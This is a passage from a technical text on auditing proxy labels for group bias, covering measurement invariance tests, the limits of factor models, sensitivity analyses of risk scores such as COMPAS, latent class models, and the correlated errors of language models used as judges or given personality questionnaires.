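Tests for DIF examine one question at a time and use the rest of the exam to match people. An auditor of a proxy label often has only four or five indicators of the construct, such as a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays, or an annotator's separate marks for an answer's accuracy, clarity and tone. With so few, matching on a total score works badly, because the total is noisy and each indicator makes up a large part of it. The auditor can instead fit one statistical model to all the indicators together and check whether it describes every group.

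### Measurement invariance and the factor model

The condition for an unbiased label also applies to a whole set of indicators. Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, uses Mellenbergh's definition and works out what it implies for factor models. If $X$ stands for all the indicators together, they are measurement invariant when

$$F(X \mid Y^*, G) = F(X \mid Y^*),$$

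where $F$ is the distribution function. Among people who are equal on the construct, every pattern of indicators has to be equally likely in each group. The condition applies only to the groups compared. Meredith notes that a test can be invariant between men and women and still fail when the analyst also divides each sex by age.

Nobody observes $Y^*$, so analysts make the definition testable by assuming a simple form for the relationship. In the multi-group factor model, indicator $i$ for a person in group $g$ is

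$$X_i = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig} Y^* + \varepsilon_i.$$

The intercept $\tau_{ig}$ is the average value of the indicator among people whose construct value is zero. The loading $\lambda_{ig}$ is how much the indicator rises when the construct rises by one unit, and the error $\varepsilon_i$ has its own variance. Because the construct has no natural units, the analyst usually fixes one loading at 1 and sets the construct's average to zero in one group. For yes-or-no indicators, a threshold replaces the intercept and marks the point at which people switch from one answer to the other.

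### The four levels of invariance

Analysts test the model in steps, and each step makes one more part of it equal across groups.

| Level | What the analyst makes equal | What the analyst can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators belong to which construct | The general structure, but no scores |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How strongly the construct relates to other variables |
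| Scalar | Also the intercepts or thresholds | Group averages on the construct |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Individual scores, including who passes a cut-off |

*Societal individualism–collectivism and uncertainty avoidance as cultural moderators*, a study of job strain in different countries, gives the reasons for the middle two steps. If loadings differ, a one-unit change in the construct changes the indicators by different amounts in each group, so a weaker correlation with an outcome in one group may reflect only a weaker indicator. If intercepts differ, equally healthy or skilled groups will have different average scores on the indicators.

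Unequal error variances matter when someone uses the scores to select people. Suppose a programme admits everyone who scores above 2, and a person's true score is 1. This person has a 2% chance of getting in if the typical error is 0.5, and a 16% chance if it is 1. Meredith therefore considers strict invariance essential for practical users of tests, and Wu, Li and Zumbo call it a necessary condition for comparing constructs at all. However, *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) lists only the first three levels as commonly tested.

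### Comparing the models

Each step adds constraints, so the model cannot fit the data better than it did before. The analyst measures the misfit with a chi-square statistic and checks how much it rises. If the new constraints are true, the rise follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom equal the number of constraints added.

*The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) tested a questionnaire about fear of AI on groups that answered it for different uses of AI, including loan decisions:

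| Constraint added | Rise in chi-square | Degrees of freedom | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loadings | 26.2 | 16 | 0.052 | Accepted |
| Equal intercepts | 32.6 | 16 | 0.008 | Rejected |
| Equal intercepts, with two constraints dropped | 21.3 | 14 | 0.094 | Accepted |
| Equal error variances | 123.1 | 24 | < 0.001 | Rejected |

A large sample makes this test reject trivial differences, and a small one lets serious differences pass. Many analysts therefore also use the comparative fit index (CFI), which sets the model's misfit against that of a baseline model in which the indicators are unrelated:

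$$\text{CFI} = 1 - \frac{\chi^2_{\text{model}} - df_{\text{model}}}{\chi^2_{\text{baseline}} - df_{\text{baseline}}}.$$

A common rule, which *Determinants of higher education teachers' intention to use technology-based exams* credits to Chen, accepts a level of invariance if the CFI falls by no more than 0.01. This rule can disagree with the chi-square test. When *A multigroup structural equation modeling analysis of students' perception, motivation, and performance* compared male and female students, constraining the intercepts to be equal raised the chi-square by 70.2 on 15 degrees of freedom, a clear rejection of equal intercepts. But the CFI fell from 0.976 to 0.966, exactly the permitted amount, and the study accepted scalar invariance.

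The cut-off also varies. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026) allows a change of 0.02 for loadings and 0.01 for intercepts, while *Validation of the French fear of missing out (FoMO) scale* uses 0.02 as its main criterion throughout. An auditor should choose a cut-off before seeing the results, and report the size of the differences as well as whether the indicators passed.

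### A false gap and how partial invariance removes it

Suppose four indicators all have loadings of 1 and intercepts of 1, except that one intercept is 0.5 in group B. The construct averages 2 in both groups.

| Average value | Indicator 1 | Indicator 2 | Indicator 3 | Indicator 4 | Mean of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.000 |
| Group B | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.875 |

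Averaging the indicators gives a gap of 0.125 between the groups, although they are equal on the construct. A factor model that forces all four intercepts to be equal still gives a gap of about 0.12 if the construct and the errors each have a variance of 1. But this model fits badly. With 500 people in each group, forcing the intercepts to be equal would raise the chi-square by about 50 on 3 degrees of freedom and lower the CFI by about 0.04, so both checks would detect the misfit.

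The remedy is partial invariance, in which the analyst lets the first intercept differ between groups and keeps the other three equal as anchor items. Those three have the same averages in both groups, so the estimated gap in the construct is zero, and the first intercept accounts for the remaining difference of 0.5. *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory* (Reise, Widaman and Pugh, 1993), which compares mood ratings from Minnesota and China, explains that a common scale requires full or partial invariance.

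One equal intercept is enough to estimate the gap, but there is then no second one to check it against. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* sets a minimum of two per construct. The correction applies only to the model's estimate, so an organisation that still uses the plain average as its label will keep the false gap unless it drops the first indicator or adds 0.5 to group B's scores on it.

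Whether a difference in one intercept is bias depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Meredith analysed twelve cognitive tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. Requiring the shared abilities to explain every difference in average scores between the sexes raised the chi-square by 47.8 on 8 degrees of freedom. One of the differences was on a test of general information, and Meredith attributes it to the men's longer education. That difference is impact if the test is supposed to measure knowledge, but bias if it is supposed to measure ability.

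### Why a shared shift is invisible

Fit statistics respond to disagreement among the indicators, which is a poor guide to the size of the false gap. Take the same example, but lower the intercepts in group B by 0.2 and vary how many indicators are affected:

| Indicators shifted by 0.2 | Typical rise in chi-square with 1,000 people | Fall in CFI | False gap in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 10.5 | 0.006 | 0.05 |
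| 2 of 4 | 13 | 0.009 | 0.10 |
| 3 of 4 | 10.5 | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.20 |

The chi-square must rise by 7.8 to be significant here, and chance alone raises it by 3 on average. Every row passes the 0.01 rule for the CFI. When three indicators are shifted, partial invariance makes matters worse, as purification does when most questions are unfair. Freeing the intercept of the one fair indicator gives a perfect fit but a false gap of 0.20.

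The last row holds for any sample size, and the proof takes one line. Suppose something lowers every indicator in group B by $c$, and all the loadings are 1. Then in group B

$$X_i = (\tau_i - c) + Y^* + \varepsilon_i = \tau_i + (Y^* - c) + \varepsilon_i.$$

The left-hand version describes biased indicators, and the right-hand version describes fair indicators in a group whose members are all lower on the construct by $c$. Both give the same distribution of data, so we cannot distinguish them using any statistic calculated from the indicators. The data will pass all four levels of invariance, and the estimated gap will be wrong by $c$.

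If the loadings differ, the invisible shift is the one proportional to them:

$$(\tau_i - c\lambda_i) + \lambda_i Y^* + \varepsilon_i = \tau_i + \lambda_i (Y^* - c) + \varepsilon_i.$$

An equal shift in indicators with very different loadings would therefore be partly detectable. The same argument applies to the loadings. If all of them are 20% smaller in one group, people in that group will appear to vary less on the construct.

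Health records are an obvious place to look for a shared shift. Suppose group B is sicker than group A by 0.3 units, but poor access to care lowers its diagnoses, prescriptions, specialist visits and spending by 0.5 units each. The model will fit perfectly but estimate that group B is healthier by 0.2 units.

A home blood test, sent to a random sample and returned by nearly everyone, could expose the problem because it would disagree with the other four indicators. But the disagreement would not show whether the blood test or the other four were biased. An analyst who went by fit alone would free the intercept of the blood test and keep the four biased indicators as anchors. Using the blood test as the anchor instead requires an argument about how each measure was produced.

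Ratings of chatbot answers have the same weakness. If annotators score answers in dialect half a point lower on accuracy, clarity, helpfulness and tone because of the dialect, all four scores will be consistently lower for those answers. Asking the same annotators for ten scores instead of four would make the scale look more reliable without revealing the bias. The auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on their ratings, such as whether the code in an answer runs.

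### Authoritarianism among Black and white Americans

American political scientists often measure authoritarianism with four questions about which quality matters more in a child: independence or respect for elders, curiosity or good manners, self-reliance or obedience, and being considerate or well behaved. Black Americans score higher than white Americans on this scale, yet they express more egalitarian policy preferences. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (Bang Quan Zheng, 2026) tested whether the questions work differently in the two groups. For instance, someone might choose respect for elders because of family norms rather than a wish for strict social control.

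The study used four national surveys from 2008 and 2016. It added four anchor items to each set of four questions. These items came from the same survey and included questions about enjoying complex problems, being able to relax, or feeling warm towards various social groups. Equal loadings passed the chi-square test in all four surveys, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.71, but equal thresholds failed in all four. In most of the surveys, Black respondents chose the authoritarian answer at a lower level of the underlying trait.

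Zheng checked the method on simulated surveys of 1,000 people, half in each group, with a true gap of 0.2. Four of the eight items had thresholds that differed between groups by up to 0.5, and the other four were fair. Over 500 runs of each condition, the average of the biased items moved further from the true gap as the threshold difference grew. The partial invariance estimate, which used the fair items as anchors, stayed close to 0.2 in nearly all conditions. Its advantage shrank when the items were very noisy, and the method often failed to give stable estimates when the items were weakly related to the trait.

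In the real surveys, modelling the differences reduced the gap in authoritarianism but did not remove it, although the 2008 Cooperative Campaign Analysis Project (CCAP) did not fit this pattern. On issues such as immigration and terrorism, authoritarianism implied almost no difference between Black and white respondents when measured with the ordinary scale, but the corrected scores implied larger and more consistent differences.

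The anchors are the weak point. In the simulation, they measured the trait well, and the analyst knew they were fair. For the surveys, Zheng deliberately chose items unrelated to authoritarianism, and in the CCAP none had a loading above 0.1. The model in effect divides a difference on an anchor by the anchor's loading to get a difference on the construct, so with a loading of 0.05, a stray difference of 0.01 becomes 0.2. The anchors also failed their own test of equal thresholds in three of the four surveys, so some of the misfit in the main analysis may come from them.

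The paper is also inconsistent about what it held equal. The main text describes the anchors as fixed and the child-rearing questions as free, but the appendix describes the reverse. The appendix also prints identical thresholds for the child-rearing questions in two surveys, so at least one table must be wrong. The study gives good reason to doubt the ordinary scale, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much of the gap is real.

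### Personality tests for language models

Researchers often give language models questionnaires written for people and report the scores as the model's personality or values. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such scores have no clear meaning until someone shows that the test works the same way in models. A test's designers choose its questions and estimate its loadings on a particular human population. A model may relate to those questions differently, or the construct may not apply to it, just as a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm could display a number although the robot has no pulse.

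The statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" is meant to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so the trait explained about 36% of the variation in answers. When Sühr and colleagues gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6%. The statement had no strong loading on any other trait.

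This is an illustration, not a formal test of invariance. It compares loadings from a principal component analysis, and it had to omit 18 of the 60 questions because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. Other work is consistent with it, however. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an earlier study by Dorner and colleagues in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. The five-factor model fitted their answers badly even where the usual measure of reliability looked acceptable.

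Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show how a shared shift can produce that false reliability. They compared 56 models with 20,993 people on a 300-item personality test. Some of its statements are forward-keyed, so that agreement means more of the trait ("I worry about things"), and others are reverse-keyed ("I keep my cool"). If $\theta$ is the trait, $b$ a preference for one end of the scale and $m$ the midpoint, the expected averages are

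$$\text{Forward: } \theta + b, \qquad \text{Reverse: } 2m - \theta + b.$$

If all items are forward-keyed, the bias $b$ shifts every indicator and can't be distinguished from the trait. A model that answers 4 out of 5 to everything would get a high worry score. If some items are reverse-keyed and answers are measured from the midpoint of 3, half the difference between the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed averages gives the trait (here 0, exactly the midpoint), and half their sum gives the bias (here one point towards agreement).

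In people, correlations between the forward and reverse averages ranged from −0.69 to −0.82, as expected if the trait drives the answers. In models, they ranged from +0.61 to +0.81. Meyer and colleagues calculate that the bias accounts for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. The leading commercial models were less biased than open ones, but their profiles still changed with the choice of items.

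Reverse-keyed items reveal only a preference for one end of the scale. A model biased toward agreeable-looking answers will agree with the kind statements and reject the unkind ones, just as an agreeable model would. For the same reason, asking annotators to rate how unhelpful an answer is would not expose a prejudice against dialect.

Even a familiar pattern of answers may arise because a model recognises the test. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) reworded a personality questionnaire to make its target traits less obvious. Across eight models, the share of variation in answers explained by the target trait fell from 49% to 24%. The scores also do not reliably predict what models do. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models for sexism, racism and moral views, and found that the scores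 did not match behaviour in practical tasks and sometimes ran in the opposite direction.

### What counts as a population of models

Loadings describe how answers vary across a population, and it is unclear what the population of language models is. When Sühr and colleagues ran GPT-4 100 times, the variation came from random sampling of one model's output. Those runs are closer to one person retaking a test 100 times than to 100 people taking it once, and a single person's answers might not show the five factors either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable.

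Meyer and colleagues instead count each model as one respondent, which matches the human data better. But they count different sizes of the same model separately, and models from one developer often share training data and methods, so 56 models provide less independent evidence than 56 people. There is also no agreed list of models to sample from at random. Sühr and colleagues mention a public leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them built on a few originals, and new releases keep changing the mix.

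In a third approach, a model answers as particular people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and compared the answers with those of 263 employees. This method makes the intended population clear, but it tests how well models imitate people, not what the models themselves are like. The imitation was also imperfect, since a simple classifier could almost always tell the models' answers from human ones, and the models used a narrower range of the scale.

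An index that works differently in two countries also gives no single human standard for judging a model. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reports that a well-known index of emancipative values fails invariance tests between countries, and that the index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects strict invariance as a requirement.

These difficulties are smaller when the things being measured are chatbot answers rather than test-takers. A developer can define the population as all the answers a chatbot gave in one month, draw a random sample in each language, and test whether several quality ratings have the same loadings and intercepts across languages. The test would still miss a shift shared by all the ratings.

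## What can be learned without gold-standard labels

Sometimes nobody can collect a gold standard because, for example, no investigator can establish which released defendants committed crimes that the police never discovered. With a single label per case, an auditor can't separate bias from impact using the data alone, but can work out which assumptions would change the conclusion. With several imperfect labels per case, the auditor can estimate the labels' error rates, but only by assuming something about how the errors are related.

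### Why one label per case is not enough

One label per case gives the auditor a single number for each group, the label rate, from which to work out three unknowns: the true rate, the label's sensitivity and its false positive rate. In the running example, every row below produces the same 16% label rate in group B:

| Sensitivity in group B | False positives in group B | True rate in group B | What it implies if group A's true rate is 20% |
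|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 12.9% | The whole gap is impact |
| 60% | 5% | 20.0% | The whole gap is bias |
| 50% | 5% | 24.4% | Group B has the higher true rate |
| 90% | 10% | 7.5% | Bias hides half of a real gap |

The first row uses group A's error rates. A larger sample would not help distinguish between the rows, because they all predict the same data.

Recording more about each person doesn't help if the errors can depend on what is recorded. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) gives an example of two populations with different true outcomes that produce identical records.

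If errors instead depend only on whether someone is a true case, people with a higher chance of a positive label also have a higher chance of being true cases, so a model can rank them correctly. But the right cut-off can't be found without knowing the label's error rates. If someone has a 40% chance of a positive label and the false positive rate is 5%, their chance of being a true case is 41% if the label's sensitivity is 90%, and 64% if it is 60%. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) is about this problem, and the Bayes classifier in its title is the rule that makes the fewest possible mistakes.

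Some statistical models estimate error rates from single labels, but only by assuming a shape for the true rate. A logistic curve runs from 0 to 1, so if the label rate levels off at 5% for some people and 90% for others, a logistic model will attribute the gaps of 5% and 10% to label errors. The data would look the same if the labels were correct and the true rate levelled off at those values.

### Sensitivity analysis

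In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor varies one unknown over a plausible range and reports how the conclusion changes. In the running example, suppose the auditor trusts the error rates for group A and the 5% false positive rate for group B, but not group B's sensitivity. Group A's true rate is 7.1 points higher than group B's if that sensitivity is 90%, and 3.1 points higher if it is 70%. At 60% the gap disappears, and below 60% it reverses. The auditor can then ask people who know how the label arises whether a sensitivity of 60% is believable.

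The reversal value depends on the other assumptions. If only 2% of non-cases in group B were wrongly labeled positive, the gap would disappear at a sensitivity of 72%.

Fogliato and colleagues applied this approach to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. The label is rearrest. They assumed that the police never arrest innocent people and, for simplicity, that arrest records are accurate for Black defendants. They then varied the share of white defendants who reoffend without getting caught.

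Measured against rearrest, COMPAS was about equally well calibrated for both races (p = 0.49). The difference would become statistically significant if just 20 white reoffenders had escaped arrest, all with a score of 8 out of 10. If no more than a tenth of white reoffenders at any score escaped arrest, it would take 30 undetected reoffenders. In data from Pennsylvania, a different score overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. That problem could disappear if 6.9% of white reoffenders escaped arrest.

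These figures assume the most damaging or most helpful arrangement of the errors. A score of 8 already had the largest racial gap in the COMPAS data, and a change in statistical significance can reflect a small change in calibration. The Pennsylvania result is harder to dismiss because a 6.9% difference in detection is plausible for some crimes. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. They found little evidence of such a difference for violent crime.

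### The Fragility of Fairness

Fogliato and colleagues had to derive a formula for each fairness measure. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, automated the process:

1. Draw a causal graph of how the recorded data differ from the data the auditor wants.
2. Choose a parameter for the size of the problem, and add any assumptions the auditor can defend. For proxy labels, the parameter is $P(\tilde{Y} \neq Y^*)$, the share of people whose label is wrong.
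3. For each value of the parameter, use an optimisation program to find the lowest and highest values of the fairness measure that fit the data and the assumptions.

The method needs only each person's group, label and predicted class, so an outside auditor can use it without seeing the model's inputs.

The share of wrong labels only loosely limits the true gap, because it doesn't specify how the errors are split between the groups. In the running example, 9% of labels are wrong if the groups are the same size. An auditor who knew only that figure would have to allow for all the errors falling in one group, so the true gap could be anything from 24 points in one direction to 12 points in the other.

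Extra assumptions narrow the range, sometimes greatly. Fawkes and colleagues first reproduced the earlier COMPAS bounds, then assumed that a reoffender's chance of getting caught depends only on race. Rearrested people are then a random sample of all reoffenders of their race, so the score's false negative rate among them matches the true rate for that race, however many reoffenders are never caught. But this result depends entirely on the assumption, and would be wrong if, for instance, the police patrolled some neighbourhoods more heavily and people there also had higher scores. Fawkes and colleagues therefore advise starting with as few assumptions as possible, then adding them one at a time to see which ones the result depends on.

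They also trained 18 classifiers on each of 14 data sets that fairness researchers often use, and calculated how unfair each classifier could be at different levels of error. Even small amounts of error could make a fairness result uninformative. On census data, with at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of the population missing, a classifier trained to have equal error rates for both groups could have the largest possible gap between those rates.

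Measures that compare how often positive or negative predictions are correct were generally the most fragile, though the order varied between data sets. Demographic parity, which compares the share of each group that the model selects, was the most robust. It doesn't use the label, so errors in the label can't affect it, and its robustness is therefore no reason to prefer it as a definition of fairness.

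### Inferring error rates from several labels

Suppose each patient has three imperfect labels for the same illness, such as a diagnosis, a prescription and a hospital stay. A latent class model treats the true status as unobserved and infers it from how the labels agree. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic version in 1979.

The model usually assumes conditional independence, which means that among people with the same true status, an error in one label doesn't make an error in another more likely. Write $\pi$ for the true rate and $J_i$ for label $i$'s sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The covariance between two labels, which measures how much they move together, is then

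$$C_{12} = \pi(1-\pi)J_1J_2.$$

With three labels, the analyst can isolate the quality of one of them:

$$\frac{C_{12}\,C_{13}}{C_{23}} = \pi(1-\pi)J_1^2.$$

Three yes-or-no labels have eight possible patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 100%, so the data supply seven separate numbers. The unknowns also number seven: the true rate and each label's sensitivity and specificity. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023) cites earlier proofs that at least three informative labels per example are necessary. The analyst must also assume that the labels are better than chance, because otherwise swapping cases and non-cases would fit the data equally well.

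Fitting the model separately in each group gives the group-specific error rates an auditor needs to detect label choice bias. But the result can be completely wrong if the labels share a cause of error. Suppose about 35% of the true cases in group B never see a doctor, and their three records look like those of healthy people. Each label catches 90% of the remaining cases, with independent errors, so its overall sensitivity is 60%. The true rate is 20%.

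The latent class model fits these data perfectly with a true rate of 12.9% and a sensitivity of 90%. It classifies the people who never see a doctor as healthy, so it attributes the whole gap between the groups to impact. More labels from medical records would not reveal the mistake, just as more indicators don't reveal a shift they all share.

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, examine what remains without conditional independence. They prove that if errors may be related in any way, the true rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, however many labels each case has. Outside evidence that a label's sensitivity is at least $a$ and its specificity at least $b$ narrows the range to

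$$\frac{p + b - 1}{b} \le \pi \le \frac{p}{a},$$

where $p$ is the label rate and the limits can't go below 0 or above 1. In the running example, minimums of 60% and 95% put the true rate between 17.9% and 36.7% in group A and between 11.6% and 26.7% in group B. The ranges overlap, so either group could have the higher rate. To be sure that it is group A, with the same minimum specificity, the auditor would need evidence that the label's sensitivity in group B is above 89%.

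Conditional independence is especially doubtful for language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that they share training data and often belong to the same model family. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the dependence among nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold standard for each item was the majority view of 100 people.

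If the nine judges had erred independently, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single judge. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. Kohli calculates that the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The Dawid-Skene method and weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy. Some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the items came from a collection built to study human disagreement. But item difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed, explained only 7% of the shortfall.

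### Repeated judgements from one language model

Asking one model the same question ten times is a cheaper option. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested what the repetitions add. Seven open models judged whether each of 250 answers to reasoning questions matched the correct answer, ten times under each of three prompts, for a total of 52,500 judgements. Human labels were available to check the results.

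The models tended to repeat their mistakes. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgements of the same answer, $N$ judgements are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.8$, ten judgements are worth 1.2 and a million are worth 1.25. On the half of the study where right and wrong answers were equally common, ten judgements were worth between 1.07 and 1.81.

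An ordinary latent class model assumes that the number of positive judgements follows one binomial distribution for correct answers and another for wrong ones, so all answers in a class have the same chance of acceptance. Under this model, a judge that accepts the same wrong answer ten times out of ten appears to err rarely because its judgements are consistent. Zhang and Martinez replaced the binomial distributions with beta-binomial ones, in which each answer has its own chance of acceptance. These chances vary around an average for each class, and $\rho$ describes how much.

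| | Binomial | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 95% intervals that contained the true false positive rate (balanced data) | 0% | 90% |
| Average width of those intervals | 4 points | 53 points |
| Settings where the model underestimated total error | 42 of 42 | 26 of 42 |

The new model's interval reflects the uncertainty much better, but at 53 points wide it gives little information about how often a judge is wrong. The interval also depends on the assumed shape of the variation. When $\rho$ is unknown, determining the error rates generally requires at least five judgements per answer, and as $\rho$ approaches 1 even an unlimited number isn't enough. In simulations with ten judgements and $\rho = 0.9$, the model underestimated a total error of 25 points by about 19.

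The judge must also accept correct answers more often than wrong ones. In seven settings, the judges did not, and the model's estimates ranked wrong answers above correct ones. The judges had no access to the correct answer in any of these settings. Without human labels, the counts would not have shown that the ranking was reversed.

Zhang and Martinez extend the model to estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a new prompt, on the share of correct answers. The extension assumes that the judge's error rates are the same with and without the treatment. If the groups are the two prompts, this assumes there is no label choice bias, so the extended model can't be used to test for it.

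A few human labels helped more than further repetition. In three settings with weak judges, labelling 5% of the answers (five to seven answers) cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 percentage points to 3. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers chose the labelled answers to match the true mix of right and wrong answers.

### When an extra predictor makes a model worse

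Assumptions about the label also affect which inputs a model should have. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that a predictor can improve predictions of the label while making predictions of the construct worse. Developers often run this risk by including every available predictor, on the theory that useless ones do no harm.

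Their main example is rearrest as a proxy for reoffending. Consider two people with the same number of past arrests, one of whom lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer crimes, so if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, they are less likely to reoffend. But they are more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests will therefore raise their risk score when it should lower it.

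Zanger-Tishler and colleagues express this in a simple model. Let $Z$ be the level of policing, $B_0$ and $B_1$ past and future criminal behaviour, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ past and future arrests:

$$B_t = \beta Z + \text{other causes}, \qquad A_t = \alpha Z + \gamma B_t + \text{noise}.$$

All variables have mean 0 and variance 1. The table covers the case where policing is unrelated to behaviour ($\beta = 0$), using the paper's value of 0.4 for $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and the link between past and future behaviour. Guessing the average for everyone would give a mean squared error of 1.

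| Model | Weight on past arrests | Weight on policing | Error for arrests | Error for behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on arrests, without policing | 0.22 | none | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Trained on arrests, with policing | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Best possible for behaviour | 0.19 | −0.08 | 1.01 | 0.97 |

Adding policing to the model improves its predictions of arrests but makes it worse than no model at all for predicting behaviour. The best model for behaviour appears to have no predictive value when tested on arrests.

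In a linear model, leaving out a predictor improves predictions of the construct if, among people who are alike on the other predictors, its relationships with the label and the construct have opposite signs, or it has no relationship with the construct. If the label differs from the construct only by independent noise, adding predictors generally helps.

An analyst can calculate the relationship with the label but has to assume the one with the construct. To show what difference this makes, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. The ages, arrest histories, locations and rearrests were real. The reoffending was simulated, with probability

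$$P(B_1 = 1) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(-1 - \tfrac{1}{100}\text{age} + \tfrac{1}{2}A_0 + \rho Z\right),$$

where $A_0$ is now the number of past arrests, $Z$ marks a heavily policed area, and $\rho$ is the assumed link between area and reoffending. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the probability is 43% outside such an area. Inside one, it is 31% if $\rho$ is −0.5.

The model without location was better at ranking people by their risk of reoffending when $\rho$ was negative, and the model with location was better when $\rho$ was sufficiently positive. Because the real records can't determine $\rho$, the study shows what someone would have to believe about crime and policing to justify using or excluding location, but not whether courts should use it.

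The researchers had more information in a second test, which used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained two models to predict costs, one with all 150 predictors and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients. Part of its advantage may arise because current and future conditions both depend on what doctors record.

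*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* found a related pattern across several data sets. Label bias reduced fairness more when the other predictors revealed people's group, and removing those predictors could reduce the harm.

### Putting priors on the label's errors

Dropping a predictor also discards any information it carries about the label's errors. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) instead keeps the predictor and models how the construct produces the label. The analyst gives each unknown a prior, which is a range of plausible values with a probability for each, and then updates the priors wherever the data are informative.

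In the arrest example, the data can't update all of them. Arrests rise with policing by $\alpha + \gamma\beta$, where $\alpha$ is the effect of enforcement and $\gamma\beta$ the part due to behaviour. Only the total is visible. With the other values as before, each row below would produce exactly the same records of neighbourhoods and arrests:

| Assumed link between policing and behaviour ($\beta$) | Effect of enforcement ($\alpha$) | Total rise in arrests | Correct weight on policing when predicting behaviour |
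|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The data determine the total of impact and bias, but the prior determines the split between them and the sign of the weight. A regression on arrests has no explicit prior, but its weight of 0.37 on policing would be correct for predicting behaviour only if $\beta$ were about 0.45.

In simulations, the hierarchical model predicted behaviour better than the regressions with and without policing, and almost as well as a model trained on behaviour itself. Its errors were unrelated to neighbourhood. But Mikhaeil and colleagues centred the priors for $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on the true values. When they used wrong values, accuracy fell, and a wrong $\beta$ made the errors differ systematically between neighbourhoods again. The model's performance therefore depended on good prior knowledge.

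Their second example had better evidence for the priors. They used diagnoses recorded in an American health survey to predict who had diabetes. Earlier research had estimated that, among people with diabetes, 29% of the uninsured and 16% of the insured were undiagnosed. The model assumed that nobody had a false diagnosis and that uninsured people needed more severe symptoms to be diagnosed. They based the size of that difference on the earlier estimates.

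The survey had also measured blood sugar, which the researchers held back to check the predictions. Ordinary regressions trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk of diabetes, and including insurance status made the underestimate worse for uninsured people. The hierarchical model's predictions closely matched the measured rates for both insured and uninsured people.

This success depended on a gold standard from elsewhere, because estimating how many people have undiagnosed diabetes requires testing people who have no diagnosis. The approach is close to correcting a label with known error rates, except that it also gives predictions for individuals. No comparable test exists for undetected crime. Surveys of self-reported offences offer some evidence, but Mikhaeil and colleagues conclude that predictions of crime from arrests will always depend on prior assumptions about crime.

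## Testing human and automatic raters for group-dependent severity

Whether a person or a language model marks a comment as insulting depends on how hostile the comment is, the level of hostility named in the question, and how readily the rater answers yes. Comparing marks between groups of comments doesn't separate these factors. If several raters mark overlapping sets of comments, a statistical model can separate the factors and then test whether a rater answers yes more or less readily depending on which group a comment is about.

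### The many-facet Rasch model

The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989 and which adds raters to the ordinary Rasch model. Write $P_k$ for the chance that rater $j$ puts object $n$ in category $k$ on question $i$. Then

$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_n - (\delta_i + \alpha_j + \tau_k).$$

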